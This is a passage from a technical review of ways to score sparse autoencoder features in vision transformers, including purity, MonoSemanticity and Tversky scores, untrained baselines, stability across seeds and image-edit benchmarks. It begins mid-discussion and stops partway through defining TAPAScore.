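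Like entropy, purity penalises broad concepts. The dog feature with 100 breeds has a purity of 0.01. The number of features active on each image also limits purity. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, 50 per class. If a TopK autoencoder has 8,192 features and 64 are active on each image, a feature fires on about 390 images on average. A feature that fires that often cannot have a binary purity above $50/390 \approx 0.13$, however clear its meaning. Jacquier and colleagues report average binary purities of 0.244, 0.127 and 0.065 for 32, 64 and 128 active features in a vision transformer trained on labelled images. Most of that fall would be expected from the number of active features alone, so binary purity is useful for comparing autoencoders with the same number of active features, but not for choosing that number.

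Measuring purity only on the images that activate a feature most strongly avoids this limit but ignores weaker responses. The dogs-and-cats feature would get a perfect score on its top ten images, even though it responds to both animals.

### The MonoSemanticity score

A score that compares the images directly needs no labels. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, pass every image through a separate image encoder and compute the cosine similarity $s_{nm}$ between the resulting vectors for each pair of images. They rescale a feature's activations so that the smallest is 0 and the largest is 1. With $\tilde a_n$ for the rescaled activation on image $n$, the MonoSemanticity score is

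$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m}.$$

The measure is the average similarity of image pairs, with more weight on pairs in which both images activate the feature strongly. Weighting all images avoids having to choose a number of top-activating images, which would suit some features better than others.

Pach and colleagues tested the score against human judgement by showing people two sets of images, each from a different feature, and asking which set was more focused on one thing. They collected three answers to each of 1,000 questions from a total of 71 people. The majority agreed with the score on 82.8% of the questions. Agreement rose from 56.6% when the scores differed by less than 0.1 to 100% when they differed by more than 0.8. The score therefore tracks how similar a set of images looks to people, but a small difference in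 score between two features is a poor guide to which one people will find more focused.

A feature that responds to several concepts can have a higher similarity score than a feature for one concept. If two images of the same object have a similarity of 0.8 and two images of different objects have a similarity of 0, a feature that fires equally on ten violins and ten toilets has a mean similarity over all pairs of $0.8 \times 90/190 \approx 0.38$, because 90 of the 190 pairs show the same object. A feature for dogs that fires on 20 breeds, with a similarity of 0.4 between any two, scores 0.40. With 18 violins and two toilets, the mixed feature scores 0.65, well above the dog feature. A low score shows that the images vary, but a person still has to find out why.

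Pach and colleagues scored autoencoders for CLIP, using DINOv2 as the separate encoder. Across five layers, the highest score of any original CLIP unit was 0.01. In autoencoders with no more features than the layer had units, the best features scored 0.57 to 0.73 with BatchTopK, and 0.82 to 0.86 with Matryoshka training added. At 64 times the width, the best feature scored 1.00 in every layer.

These maxima exaggerate the improvement. A feature that fires on only two near-identical photographs scores close to 1, and a wider dictionary is more likely to contain one. The scoring also puts the original units at a disadvantage. They are rarely at their minimum, so almost every image keeps some weight after rescaling, and a unit's score is close to the average similarity of all pairs in the collection even if its strongest images are alike. Autoencoder features avoid this problem because they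 are exactly zero on most images, which therefore get no weight.

The whole distribution of scores is more informative than the best feature's score. Even at equal width, about 90% of the autoencoder's features scored higher than the original units. Scores rose overall up to four times the width and then fell. The widest dictionaries scored lower overall than the narrowest, although the number of high-scoring features kept growing. Using fewer active features per image also raised scores but worsened reconstruction. The autoencoder reproduced 74.9% of the variance with 50 active features and 31.3% with one. Pach and colleagues chose 20, which reproduced 66.8%.

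### Dependence on the encoder

*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, July 2026) showed that the MonoSemanticity score depends on the encoder used to compare images. Some encoders are anisotropic, meaning their vectors crowd around a few directions, so even unrelated images have similar vectors. The average cosine similarity between images was 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP2 (another model trained on images and text) and 0.07 for a convolutional version of DINOv3. MonoSemanticity scores were also highest with CLIP and lowest with DINOv3.

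Under this formula, a feature that fires on images at random has an expected score equal to the average similarity of all image pairs, which is about 0.52 with this CLIP encoder and 0.07 with this DINOv3 encoder. A score of 0.5 is therefore slightly below the random baseline with CLIP but far above it with DINOv3. Comparing features under one fixed encoder avoids this difference in baseline, though the result still depends on how that encoder represents similarity.

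Jacquier and colleagues score each autoencoder with the encoder it was trained on, so their figures illustrate the problem. On ImageNet with 32 active features, the mean MonoSemanticity score is 0.498 for the CLIP autoencoder and 0.346 for the one trained on the supervised vision transformer. Weighted purity gives the opposite order, 0.290 for CLIP and 0.417 for the supervised model. The choice of measure can therefore decide which autoencoder looks cleaner. These results do not prove that the MonoSemanticity order is wrong, because training on labelled classes may have helped the supervised model's purity.

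Filus and Pokuciński propose a score that uses neither labels nor a separate encoder. They describe each image $n$ by the set $B_n$ of features that are active on it, counting a feature as active if it exceeds its own mean activation on the training data. The similarity of two images is the overlap of their sets:

$$J(n,m) = \frac{|B_n \cap B_m|}{|B_n \cup B_m|}.$$

The Tversky Monosemanticity Score of a feature is the average of $J$ over pairs of images that activate the feature, using at most 1,000 sampled pairs. It is named after Amos Tversky's psychological theory that similarity depends on shared and distinctive properties. The reasoning is that a feature for birds' wings should fire on images that also activate features for beaks and feathers, while a feature that mixes concepts should fire on images with little else in common.

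This score doesn't need the encoder, but it assumes that images of a single concept also share other features. A feature for the colour blue activates on skies, cars and parrots, so it would score low even though it represents one concept. A feature that mixes cows with the fields around them would score high, because its images share many other features. Filus and Pokuciński acknowledge that the score suits natural photographs, where concepts tend to appear in a reasonable context.

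The score also depends on how many features are active. Two images that share only the feature in question have an overlap of $1/19 \approx 0.053$ if each has ten active features, but $1/127 \approx 0.008$ if each has 64. Sparser autoencoders thus have an advantage unrelated to what their features mean. This may be part of the reason TopK autoencoders with ten active features scored highest in the paper.

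The correlation between the two scores over individual features was above 0.75 in 16 of the 18 autoencoders for DINOv3, but ranged from 0.22 to 0.90 across the 18 for CLIP. The scores agree best where anisotropy is lowest, as one would expect if anisotropy distorts the MonoSemanticity score. This pattern does not show which score is right when they disagree about a feature.

A further experiment compared the scores with the effect of deleting features. The researchers trained a probe to recognise 100 ImageNet classes from each autoencoder's features, set the features with the largest weights for a class to zero, and measured how much accuracy on that class fell. With four features deleted, the correlation between an autoencoder's average score and the fall in accuracy was as follows.

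| Model | Tversky score | MonoSemanticity score |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.864 | 0.653 |
| BLIP2 | 0.622 | 0.750 |
| DINOv3 | 0.876 | 0.893 |

The Tversky score predicted the effect of deletion better for CLIP, and the MonoSemanticity score predicted it better for BLIP2. Each correlation is based on only 18 autoencoders. Autoencoders with fewer active features tended to have both higher scores and larger drops, so part of the correlation may reflect the number of active features rather than any link between single-meaning features and effective deletion.

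### Assigning a shared feature

None of these measures determines which concept a shared feature should be assigned to. Suppose that the earlier feature, which fires on 90 of 100 dogs and 60 of 100 cats, fires on nothing else. Its F1 is 0.72 for "dog", 0.48 for "cat" and 0.86 for the parent concept "dog or cat". Suppose also that the dictionary has a feature that fires only on 40 of the dogs, with an F1 of 0.57 for "dog", and another that fires only on 30 of the cats, with an F1 of 0.46 for "cat". The table shows the best single-feature score for each concept under four rules.

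| The shared feature goes to | "Dog" | "Cat" | Effect of blocking all features listed for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its best concept only | 0.72 | 0.46 | Alters 60 cat images, and the list gives no warning |
| Every concept above 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.48 | Alters 60 cat images, but the list shows the overlap |
| The parent concept | 0.57 | 0.46 | Spares the cats, but the shared feature still fires on 90 dogs |
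| No concept | 0.57 | 0.46 | The same |

Bau and colleagues follow the first rule, naming each unit after its best match. This gives each feature a single name, but it understates how well the dictionary covers concepts that are not a feature's best match. Here the score for "cat" drops by only 0.02, but the score for a concept with no other feature would drop to zero.

Assigning the feature to every concept above a threshold keeps both scores. Klotz and colleagues' matching also allows attributes to share a feature, since it picks features for each attribute separately. An average over concepts can then count one mixed feature many times, so a high average does not show that the dictionary separates the concepts. Reporting the number of distinct features alongside the average would reveal this repeated counting.

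Assigning a broad feature to the parent concept is natural and gives the highest score in the example. The drawback for editing is that blocking the feature affects both dogs and cats. This approach also needs a sensible parent concept, which a mixture such as poodles and teapots does not have.

Wittenmayer and colleagues find parents from the data instead. For features $u$ and $v$, they compute

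$$C_{uv} = \frac{\sum_{p:\,u,v \text{ both active}} A_{vp}}{\sum_{p:\,v \text{ active}} A_{vp}},$$

where $A_{vp}$ is the activation of $v$ on patch $p$. The result is the share of $v$'s activation that falls on patches where $u$ is also active. If it reaches a chosen threshold, $u$ becomes a parent of $v$. A pug feature with a total activation of 50, of which 45 falls on patches where the dog feature also fires, gives $C = 0.9$. The parent may be a more general kind, as here, or a whole of which the child is a part, as with a turtle and its shell.

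This test fails when absorption occurs. If the dog feature has stopped firing on pugs, $C$ is near 0 and the method misses its link to the pug feature. The opposite error occurs with a feature that fires on nearly every patch, which becomes the parent of almost every other feature unless it is removed first.

Leaving the feature unassigned is safest when an edit must not affect other concepts. But the edit can then leave much of the target concept in place, and a low score for "dog" would wrongly suggest that the dictionary barely represents dogs.

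Which concept a feature is assigned to should depend on why it responds to several. A broad feature should be assigned to the parent concept. A feature that fires more strongly for one concept than for the others can be assigned to that concept, with a higher firing threshold. If the concepts occur together in images, the assignment should depend on which patches the feature fires on. A feature that responds to unrelated concepts should stay on the list for each of them, with a warning against editing it. A feature that fires on nearly everything should not be assigned to any concept.

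Even when a feature is correctly assigned to a narrow concept, editing it can have a broader effect later in the system. Pach and colleagues report that raising the activation of a golden retriever feature could make a vision-language model produce any dog-related output. They suggest that the language model may not distinguish breeds as finely as the feature does.

### Why training can favour mixed features

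Some mixed features help an autoencoder meet its training objective. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) describes an autoencoder as a way of transmitting activations. The rate is the amount of information needed to send the code, which the paper measures by the number of active features, and the distortion is the mean squared reconstruction error. The dictionary does not count towards the rate, because sender and receiver share it. The paper argues that rate and distortion do not fully describe an autoencoder, and adds polysemanticity as a third quantity. Mencattini and colleagues explain that, at a fixed sparsity budget, the dictionary that reconstructs best may have polysemantic features.

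An invented example shows how one feature can come to respond to several concepts. Suppose "horse" and "rider" are perpendicular directions $h$ and $r$ of length 1. Half of the inputs show a horse with a rider, represented as $h + r$, a quarter show only a horse, and a quarter show only a rider. The autoencoder has two features and can use only one per input.

- With clean features for $h$ and $r$, the error is 0 on the single inputs. On $h + r$ the autoencoder can reconstruct only one of the two, so the error is 1. The average error is 0.5.
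- With one feature for $h$ and one for the mixture $(h+r)/\sqrt{2}$, the error is 0 on $h + r$ and on the horse alone. For a rider alone, the mixed feature is the best available and leaves an error of 0.5. The average error is $0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.125$.

The mixed dictionary has a quarter of the clean dictionary's error, so training selects it, even though one of its features fires both on ridden horses and on riders without horses. With two active features per input, the clean dictionary would reconstruct every input exactly. Adding a third feature would also bring the error to 0 with one active feature per input, because the dictionary could hold $h$, $r$ and their mixture. But the horse feature would never fire on a ridden horse, so the larger dictionary would have a problem very similar to absorption instead of mixing.

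Pach and colleagues found that fewer active features give higher MonoSemanticity scores. They varied the number of active features, whereas the trade-off concerns different dictionaries with the same number, so the two results need not conflict. The score may also miss this kind of mixing. Photographs of ridden horses look alike, so a feature that fires mainly on them can score well even though it combines two concepts.

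### What changes in training can do

Matryoshka training counters absorption by requiring the first group of features, a sixteenth of the dictionary in Pach and colleagues' autoencoders, to reconstruct the input without the later groups. Training therefore does not reward a general dog feature in that group for staying inactive on pugs when a later pug feature could represent them. This is consistent with the higher scores of these autoencoders' best features at equal width, although explained variance was about 2 to 3 percentage points lower. Because the small first group must reconstruct every input, it could still contain unrelated mixtures as well as broad concepts.

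Jacquier and colleagues keep the TopK rule and add one of two penalties on the activations before it selects the largest.

- The off-support penalty sums the activations that TopK is about to discard. A feature then has a reason to stay near zero on images where it isn't among the strongest, instead of hovering just below the cut.
- The ratio penalty divides the sum of the activations by their Euclidean length. Four activations of 1 give $4/2 = 2$, while one activation of 4 gives $4/4 = 1$, so the penalty favours codes with a few dominant features.

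Both leave out features that TopK has not selected for any image in the current batch. Otherwise, the penalty would eventually kill these features, because nothing would counteract it. Without this exception, the number of dead features in one CLIP autoencoder rose from 40 to 2,514 out of 8,192.

With 32 active features on ImageNet, the off-support penalty had these effects. Reconstruction stayed about the same.

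| Model | MonoSemanticity, before and after | Binary purity, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.498 → 0.526 | 0.220 → 0.278 |
| SigLIP2 (another image-text model) | 0.586 → 0.594 | 0.285 → 0.310 |
| Supervised vision transformer | 0.346 → 0.474 | 0.244 → 0.384 |

The ratio penalty usually gave smaller gains. The researchers chose the strength of each penalty to maximise the MonoSemanticity score on validation images, so purity is the more independent check, and it improved for all three models. In the examples they show, the images that activated a feature also showed the same concept, even at the weakest activations. This suggests that the off-support penalty helps most with weak responses to other concepts. The penalty does not directly encourage the model to split a feature that responds strongly to two concepts.

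Training with labels is a more direct remedy. In SAeUron, Cywiński and Deja's method for removing concepts from a diffusion model, the features for dogs and cats overlap, so removing one animal can interfere with the other. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) cite this as a known limitation in *SAEmnesia* and give each concept its own feature. They take a trained autoencoder, find the feature with the highest normalised contrast for each of 20 objects and 50 styles, and continue training with labels. A new loss term, $-\log \sigma(v)$, pushes up $v$, the chosen feature's value before the TopK step, on inputs that contain its concept. Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Another term discourages object features from rising and falling together with style features.

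For "flowers", the highest contrast score rose from 0.017 to 0.040. In removal tests on objects, a classifier no longer recognised the target in 94.7% of images, compared with 87.2% for SAeUron, while recognition of other objects was 91.4%, compared with 85.6%. Each removal needs only one feature, so the search for good settings shrinks from 210 combinations to 7.

The term that ties features to concepts rewards a feature for firing when its concept is present, but does not penalise a dog feature for firing on cats. A second term separates object features from style features, but does not separate the features of different objects. Cassano and colleagues acknowledge that similar concepts within a group still interfere. After they removed nine objects in sequence, accuracy on the concepts meant to remain was 60.9%, compared with 48.4% for SAeUron.

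Label supervision also makes a match weaker evidence about the network. A dog feature in an autoencoder trained without labels is evidence that the concept stands out in the network's activations, but if training tied the feature to the label "dog", a high score on that label shows mainly that the training worked.

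## Tests of the scores where the right answer is known

A feature can match a label by chance, even in an autoencoder trained without labels. One can test how much a high score means by computing the score where the right answer is known, such as on an autoencoder that has learned nothing or on images assembled from a fixed list of objects.

### Chance matches

Suppose ten images have labels for a concept, and every feature fires at random on half of all images. A given feature agrees with all ten labels with probability $2^{-10}$, or 1 in 1,024. The probability that at least one of $n$ independent features does so is

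$$1 - (1 - 2^{-10})^n,$$

which is 12% for 128 features and 98% for 4,096. The larger dictionary will almost certainly contain a perfect match for the concept, although none of its features has anything to do with it. With twenty labelled images the probability for 4,096 features falls to 0.4%, but rare attributes often have few labelled examples, and a chance match need not be perfect to rank first.

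On ten new images, the matching feature would agree with only about five labels. Choosing features on one set of images and scoring them on another therefore exposes chance matches. Karl Li (2026) applied this check to feature names in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*. Li sampled 1,920 features from autoencoders for DINOv2 and SigLIP, an image-text model similar to CLIP. Li named a feature after a COCO object if masks of that object covered at least half of the feature's activation on 500 images. Only 86 features received a name, and 22 of them lost it on another 500 images.

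Scores on held-out images still need a baseline. The features of an untrained autoencoder are random directions in the network's space, but CLIP gives similar images similar vectors, so a random direction might respond mostly to water birds, and would do so on new images too. Scoring on held-out images removes the part of a score that is due to luck in the search. Comparing with an untrained autoencoder shows how much of the rest was already available in the network's vectors without training the autoencoder.

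### Trained, untrained and random features

In June 2026, Klotz and colleagues tested whether MonoSemanticity, their own scores and two others can distinguish a trained autoencoder from one that has learned nothing. Using CLIP with CUB and COCO, they compared trained autoencoders of every size and type in their study against a TopK autoencoder with random weights and against random activations.

- FMS, the Feature Monosemanticity Score, trains a predictor to relate features to labelled attributes.
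- CKNNA, centred kernel nearest-neighbour alignment, measures how well the autoencoder's code preserves which images are neighbours in the original vectors.

| Score | Untrained autoencoder, compared with trained | Random activations, compared with trained |
|---|---|---|
| Matching score | Clearly lower | Clearly lower |
| Perturbation score, from edited images | Near zero | Near zero |
| MonoSemanticity | Little change | Little change |
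| FMS | Little change on CUB, lower on COCO | Little change on CUB, lower on COCO |
| CKNNA | Higher | Lower |

Random projections preserve distances fairly well, so an untrained encoder can keep neighbouring images together without having learned any concept. This would explain the CKNNA result, and it means CKNNA is probably not a good measure of interpretability.

The sanity check is a strong argument against comparing dictionaries by their average MonoSemanticity, but not against using the score to rank features within one dictionary. Klotz and colleagues averaged the score over all features in a dictionary, and they acknowledge that monosemanticity scores were not designed to evaluate whole autoencoders. If 1,000 features score 0.50 before training and training raises 50 of them to 0.90, the average rises only to 0.52, even though the score correctly identifies the 50 good features.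 The agreement with human judges that Pach and colleagues measured still supports using the score to rank features.

Passing is also a low bar. A score that separates trained from random weights could still rank two trained autoencoders in the wrong order.

### Dictionary size after subtracting the baseline

The untrained autoencoder's matching score rose steadily between 128 and 4,096 features, for both CLIP and DINOv2 and on both image collections. The correction that Klotz and colleagues apply subtracts this score, written $F_{1,\text{rng}}$ and computed under the same matching rule:

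$$\Delta\text{MATCHScore} = \text{MATCHScore} - F_{1,\text{rng}}.$$

On CUB, with greedily chosen sets of up to three features, the best dictionary size depended heavily on the type of autoencoder.

| Type | Corrected score with CLIP | Corrected score with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | Peaks at 512 features | Peaks at 512 |
| Matryoshka | Peaks at 256 | Peaks at 256, partly recovers at larger sizes |
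| TopK | Peaks at 2,048 | Rises to 2,048 |
| JumpReLU | Dips at 256, then rises to 4,096 | Rises to 4,096 |

On COCO with CLIP, scores were higher and the declines mostly disappeared. The scores rose with dictionary size and levelled off somewhere between 512 and 2,048 features. Klotz and colleagues attribute the higher scores to COCO's smaller set of more distinct categories.

The declines on CUB may be due more to the amount of training data than to dictionary size itself. For BatchTopK and Matryoshka, reconstruction error on test images grew with dictionary size on CUB but shrank on COCO, and Klotz and colleagues interpret the growth on CUB as overfitting. CUB has fewer than 12,000 photographs, and an autoencoder trained on CLS tokens gets one vector from each. The optimum of 256 or 512 features is therefore a poor guide for someone training on ImageNet patches.

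The correction can also make scores decline as the dictionary grows. Suppose dictionaries of 256 and 4,096 features each contain a feature with an F1 of 0.8 for some attribute. If the untrained scores are 0.2 and 0.3, the corrected scores are 0.6 and 0.5, although the matches are equally good. The formula subtracts the full baseline even though luck contributed little to the 0.8. The matching procedure also uses the same labels to choose features and to compute F1. Choosing features on one set of images and scoring them on another would remove the luck directly, and the untrained autoencoder's score could then be reported alongside for reference.

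Klotz and colleagues also varied the number of active features per image in a TopK autoencoder with 1,024 features. On CUB, the corrected score was highest with 16 or 32 active features and fell sharply above that. On COCO, it was stable up to 32 and then fell. As with binary purity, part of the drop is arithmetic, because a feature that fires on many images cannot be precise for a rare attribute.

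For comparison with a method that uses labels, they trained a logistic regression probe for each attribute on the full vectors and scored its predictions in the same way. On CUB with CLIP, every type of autoencoder scored well below the probe at every size. They conclude that individual features recover only part of the attribute information in the vectors. The gap has at least two possible causes. The autoencoder may have lost the information, or it may have spread it over more features than the matching allows. A probe on the autoencoder's complete code would help to distinguish these. If it did as well as the probe on the original vectors, the information would still be there, and the limit on the number of features would be the more likely cause.

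### Collages of known objects

With photographs, one never knows for certain which concepts the network represents. *Archetypal SAE* gets closer with a benchmark in which the researchers decide what every image contains. They built twelve sets of 2,000 collages, each showing four different objects, such as gems, from a list of 9 to 20. A vision model turned each collage into one pooled vector, and the researchers trained autoencoders with exactly as many features as there were objects on the list. If $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, and $y_j$ is 1 when object $j$ is in the collage, the accuracy for that object is

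$$\text{Accuracy}_j = \max_{\lambda,\, i}\; P\big(\mathbb{1}[z_i > \lambda] = y_j\big).$$

Each object gets its best feature, at the threshold $\lambda$ that suits it best.

The paper's own design, the archetypal autoencoder, requires each decoder direction to be a weighted average of real activation vectors, with no negative weights. In practice, k-means centroids replace the full set of vectors. A relaxed version allows each direction to be a limited distance from such an average.

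| Method on DINOv2 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| k-means | 0.768 |
| PCA | 0.798 |
| ReLU autoencoder | 0.805 |
| TopK autoencoder | 0.814 |
| SemiNMF | 0.830 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 0.945 |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 0.948 |

These accuracies overstate performance, because a feature that never fires is right whenever the object is absent. If all objects are equally common, such a feature has an accuracy of $1 - 4/9 = 0.56$ with nine objects and 0.80 with twenty. If each of the twelve sets used a different number of objects, from 9 to 20, it would average 0.71. The TopK autoencoder would then be only about a third of the way from that average to a perfect score, and the archetypal one about four fifths. Chance matches have little effect here, since each search covers at most 20 features and 2,000 images.

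So standard autoencoders did poorly on an easy version of the problem. Klotz and colleagues object that collages lack visual richness, which may limit their use for testing larger autoencoders. Collages also leave out much of what makes localisation difficult. Their objects are drawn from a list, so they don't regularly appear together as boats and water do. The dictionary has only one feature per object, so it has no spare features to split a concept across, and a pooled vector cannot test spatial agreement. The simulated activations of Mencattini and colleagues include spatial structure but don't come from a vision transformer. Because collages are easier than photographs, a bad result on them is more informative than a good one, which is only weak evidence about photographs.

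*Archetypal SAE* also checks dictionaries against the weight vectors in a classifier's final layer, which are directions the network certainly uses to recognise each class. The researchers found the decoder direction most closely aligned with each class's weight vector and averaged these alignments over classes. For a supervised vision transformer, TopK autoencoders scored 0.13 with 512 features and 0.29 with 32,000. A relaxed archetypal autoencoder scored 0.15 and 0.50 at the same sizes.

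This test also needs a baseline, which random directions can provide. In a space of 768 dimensions, the usual width for a Base model, the best of 512 random directions has a cosine of about 0.11 with any given vector, and the best of 32,000 has about 0.15. The small TopK dictionary hardly improves on random directions, but the gains at 32,000 features are too large to be due to chance.

### Training again from another seed

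If a feature reflects something in the network, training should find it again from different random starting weights. *Archetypal SAE* trained each type of autoencoder four times on DINOv2 data, changing only the random seed. It then paired the features of two dictionaries one to one to maximise the average cosine similarity between paired decoder directions. This average was 0.54 for TopK, 0.71 for ReLU and 0.93 for the relaxed archetypal autoencoder.

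As a first approximation, they take an average near 0.5 to mean that half the concepts survive and unrelated ones replace the rest. But the average would also be 0.5 if every feature had a partner 60 degrees away. The difference matters for localisation because half of the features are dependable in the first case and none are in the second.

The archetypal figure may reflect a shared starting point rather than the constraint. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) point out in *Ablating Archetypes* that every archetypal run starts from the same k-means centroids. Two runs therefore have identical decoder directions before training, and may agree at the end only because neither moved far. To test this, they gave an ordinary TopK autoencoder the same starting point. They report one minus the average cosine, so lower values mean closer agreement.

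| Autoencoder on DINOv2 | Distance between two runs | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 |
| TopK, shared k-means start | 0.068 | 0.570 |
| Archetypal, shared k-means start | 0.243 | 0.542 |

With the shared start, the ordinary autoencoder was more stable than the archetypal one. In a small language model, Brzozowski and Chung also started the archetypal runs from different random dictionaries. The distance fell to about 0.35 after 50 million tokens, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK. The vision experiment used only photographs of rabbits, and neither experiment varied the training settings much, so the archetypal constraint might still help elsewhere. Brzozowski and Chung did not repeat the collage test, where the archetypal advantage remains unexplained.

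They also found that cosine similarity can overstate agreement when the activation vectors share a large common component. The k-means centroids for DINOv2 had an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.30, which dropped to zero after they subtracted the mean activation.

Even a high cosine between decoder directions doesn't guarantee that two features do the same thing, because they may fire on different patches. Li compared what the features do. The method subtracts a feature's contribution from every token at one layer, runs the remaining layers, and records the change $\delta$ in the output. It then does the same with the matched feature from another seed, which gives $\delta'$, and computes

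$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2},$$

summed over images. A pair passes if $\epsilon \le 0.25$, meaning that the two changes differ by at most half the size of the original one. Li trained five ReLU autoencoders in each of three settings, on 4,000 images, and scored the pairs on 500 others.

| Setting | Features in dictionary | Matched pairs that pass, of 2,560 | Features that pass in all four other seeds, of 640 |
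|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 (12%) | 50 (8%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 (41%) | 211 (33%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 (70%) | 368 (57%) |

The controls make these numbers convincing. No pair passed in 9,600 attempts when Li froze the second autoencoder's decoder directions at random values, or in 4,608 attempts when Li shuffled the matches among trained features. The counts barely changed on 500 new images. The tolerance of 0.25 is a choice, but at 0.1, 61% of pairs still passed in the most stable setting and 7.5% in the least stable.

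Judging the pairs by direction alone would have been misleading, because at layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs with decoder and encoder cosines both above 0.7 failed the test.

Few of the failures occurred because the second autoencoder had split a feature into several. Li tested this by replacing the single match with a weighted combination of all the second autoencoder's features. This raised the number of passes only from 1,790 to 1,852 in the most stable setting, and from 304 to 345 in the least stable.

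The share of passing pairs depends on the dictionary as well as the network. At layer 11 of DINOv2, it was 41% with 6,144 features and 70% with half as many, even though Li developed the test using the larger dictionary. The low share at layer 6 may not be due to depth, because the autoencoders there were also much less sparse, with 552 active features per token compared with 76 in the most stable setting.

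For localisation, it would be useful to know whether the "dog" feature in one run matches the "dog" feature in another. Li planned to check whether names carry over between runs, but too few features could be named from COCO's masks. Where both features in a pair had names, the names agreed in all 201 passing pairs and in 29 of 30 failing ones, so matching names are almost no evidence that two features have the same effect.

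Changing the seed can also reverse comparisons between types of autoencoder. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compares four Matryoshka variants on 34 metrics for language models, with three seeds each. On nine metrics, a different variant won with each seed, and on only nine did the same variant win with all three. If the winners were random, about 13 metrics would have three different winners and about two would have the same winner each time, so the metrics are not pure noise. Still, a small difference in matching score between two autoencoders means little unless it appears consistently over several seeds.

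Another control changes the network instead of the autoencoder and compares how stable the features are across seeds. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), this stability differed sharply between autoencoders trained on GPT-2 and those trained on a version of GPT-2 with random weights. The researchers add that automatic interpretation can produce plausible explanations even for features that do not recur.

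### Features learned from noise

Plausible names can even fit features from an autoencoder trained without photographs. Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *From Noise to Narrative*, fed 1.3 million images of pure Gaussian noise to CLIP and trained an autoencoder on the activations at each layer. They then found which of 50,000 ImageNet photographs activated each feature most strongly.

They measured semantic purity by taking a feature's top 16 images, converting their labels to vectors with CLIP's text encoder, and averaging the cosine similarity between those vectors. A feature counted as interpretable if this average was at least 0.75. Many features passed, and their top images clearly shared a theme. Some also passed a steering test, in which adding the feature's direction to the activations of 32 unrelated photographs made the model assign all 32 to the feature's class.

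Suresh and colleagues conclude that the transformer imposes familiar concepts on meaningless input. They may be right, but purity is weak evidence for this. CLIP's vectors lie close together, so the purity threshold of 0.75 is hard to interpret without the average for 16 random labels. Random directions in a trained network may also have similar-looking top images, because the network has already grouped the photographs. An untrained autoencoder on the same layers would show how many features pass the threshold for this reason. The steering test is stronger evidence, because steering along a feature's direction has to produce the class that its top images suggest.

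Either way, the result limits what a feature's name can mean. The top photographs show how the feature responds to photographs, but not what the autoencoder learned it from or whether the concept is present whenever the feature fires. A feature named "goldfish" could have an F1 of 0.9 on ImageNet and still fire on noise, because F1 counts false alarms only on the images in the collection. Anyone who plans to use a feature as a detector should therefore include images unlike the labelled ones among the negatives.

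Many of these features also do not recur across training runs. Two sets of noise-trained autoencoders with different seeds and settings shared 35% of their features in the first three layers, 14% at layers 5 and 6, and 25% in deeper layers.

The problem also occurs in autoencoders trained on ordinary ImageNet activations. Suresh and colleagues trained such autoencoders, then ran photographs with shuffled patches through CLIP. More features fired on the shuffled photographs than on the originals, especially in the middle layers, and the increase was larger for smaller patches. The autoencoders used ReLU, so some of the extra activations may be weak ones that a higher threshold would remove.

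## Tests that change the image or the feature

A feature can match a label on new photographs, and score far above an untrained baseline, while responding to something that only accompanies the concept. Klotz and colleagues show the four photographs that most strongly activate the feature matched to "sports ball" in COCO. All four are tennis scenes, but one contains no visible ball, so the feature may respond to the court, the racket or the players' clothes. In CUB, the features matched to "orange upperparts" retrieved four orange birds, but three were orange on the underside.

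An intervention breaks up such associations. Researchers can edit the image, for example by removing the ball and leaving the court, and check whether the feature stops firing. This shows what the feature responds to. They can also keep the image unchanged, remove the feature's contribution from the transformer's activations, and see how the output changes. This shows whether the later layers use the feature. The two tests can give different results. A ball feature might respond only to balls yet have no effect on a classifier's output, while a court feature might be the main reason the classifier outputs "tennis ball".

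### Image pairs that differ in one attribute or object

Klotz and colleagues built two collections of image pairs, synCUB and synCOCO, using Flux2, a model that edits images according to written instructions.

Each synCUB pair shows the same bird before and after an edit to one trait. The edit adds one attribute, such as "spotted breast", and removes another, such as "solid breast". Flux2 makes each edit from the original photograph, a second photograph of a bird with the desired trait, and an instruction to preserve the first bird's identity, pose and background. The collection has 2,933 pairs and covers 43 attributes.

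synCOCO contains only removals, because an object added to a busy scene often looks implausible. In each photograph, the researchers chose the object category with the fewest instances, or the largest object if there was a tie, and had Flux2 remove every instance. They generated 9,000 edits, inspected about 4,000 and kept 2,534, which cover 79 of COCO's 80 categories.

The editor makes many mistakes. People rejected 36% of the 2,504 synCOCO edits that an automatic classifier had passed, mostly because part of the object was still there. Every remaining synCOCO pair has passed a human check. In synCUB, people inspected only the pairs that the classifier flagged, and removed 130. In a later blind check, reviewers rejected 10.7% of a sample of unflagged pairs, so Klotz and colleagues put the remaining error rate at roughly 10%. The true rate may be slightly higher, because the same reviewers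 rejected 20.7% of a sample of flagged pairs, while the original inspection had removed only about 8% of the flagged pairs.

### How TAPAScore works

The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score, or TAPAScore, measures whether the features matched to an attribute switch on when an edit adds it and off when an edit removes it. Let $z_i$ be the binarised activation of feature $i$ on the original image and $\hat z_i$ its binarised activation on the edited one. Let $I_{\text{add}}$ be the set of features matched to the added attribute and $I_{\text{rem}}$ the set matched to the removed one. A set counts as active if any of its features fires, which is the same as taking the maximum. For one pair,

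$$\delta_{\text{add}} = \max_{i \in I_{\text{add}}} \hat z_i - \max_{i \in I_{\text{add}}} z_i, \qquad \delta_{\text{rem}} = \max_{i \in I_{\text{rem}}} \hat z_i - \max_{i \in I_{\text{rem}}} z_i .$$

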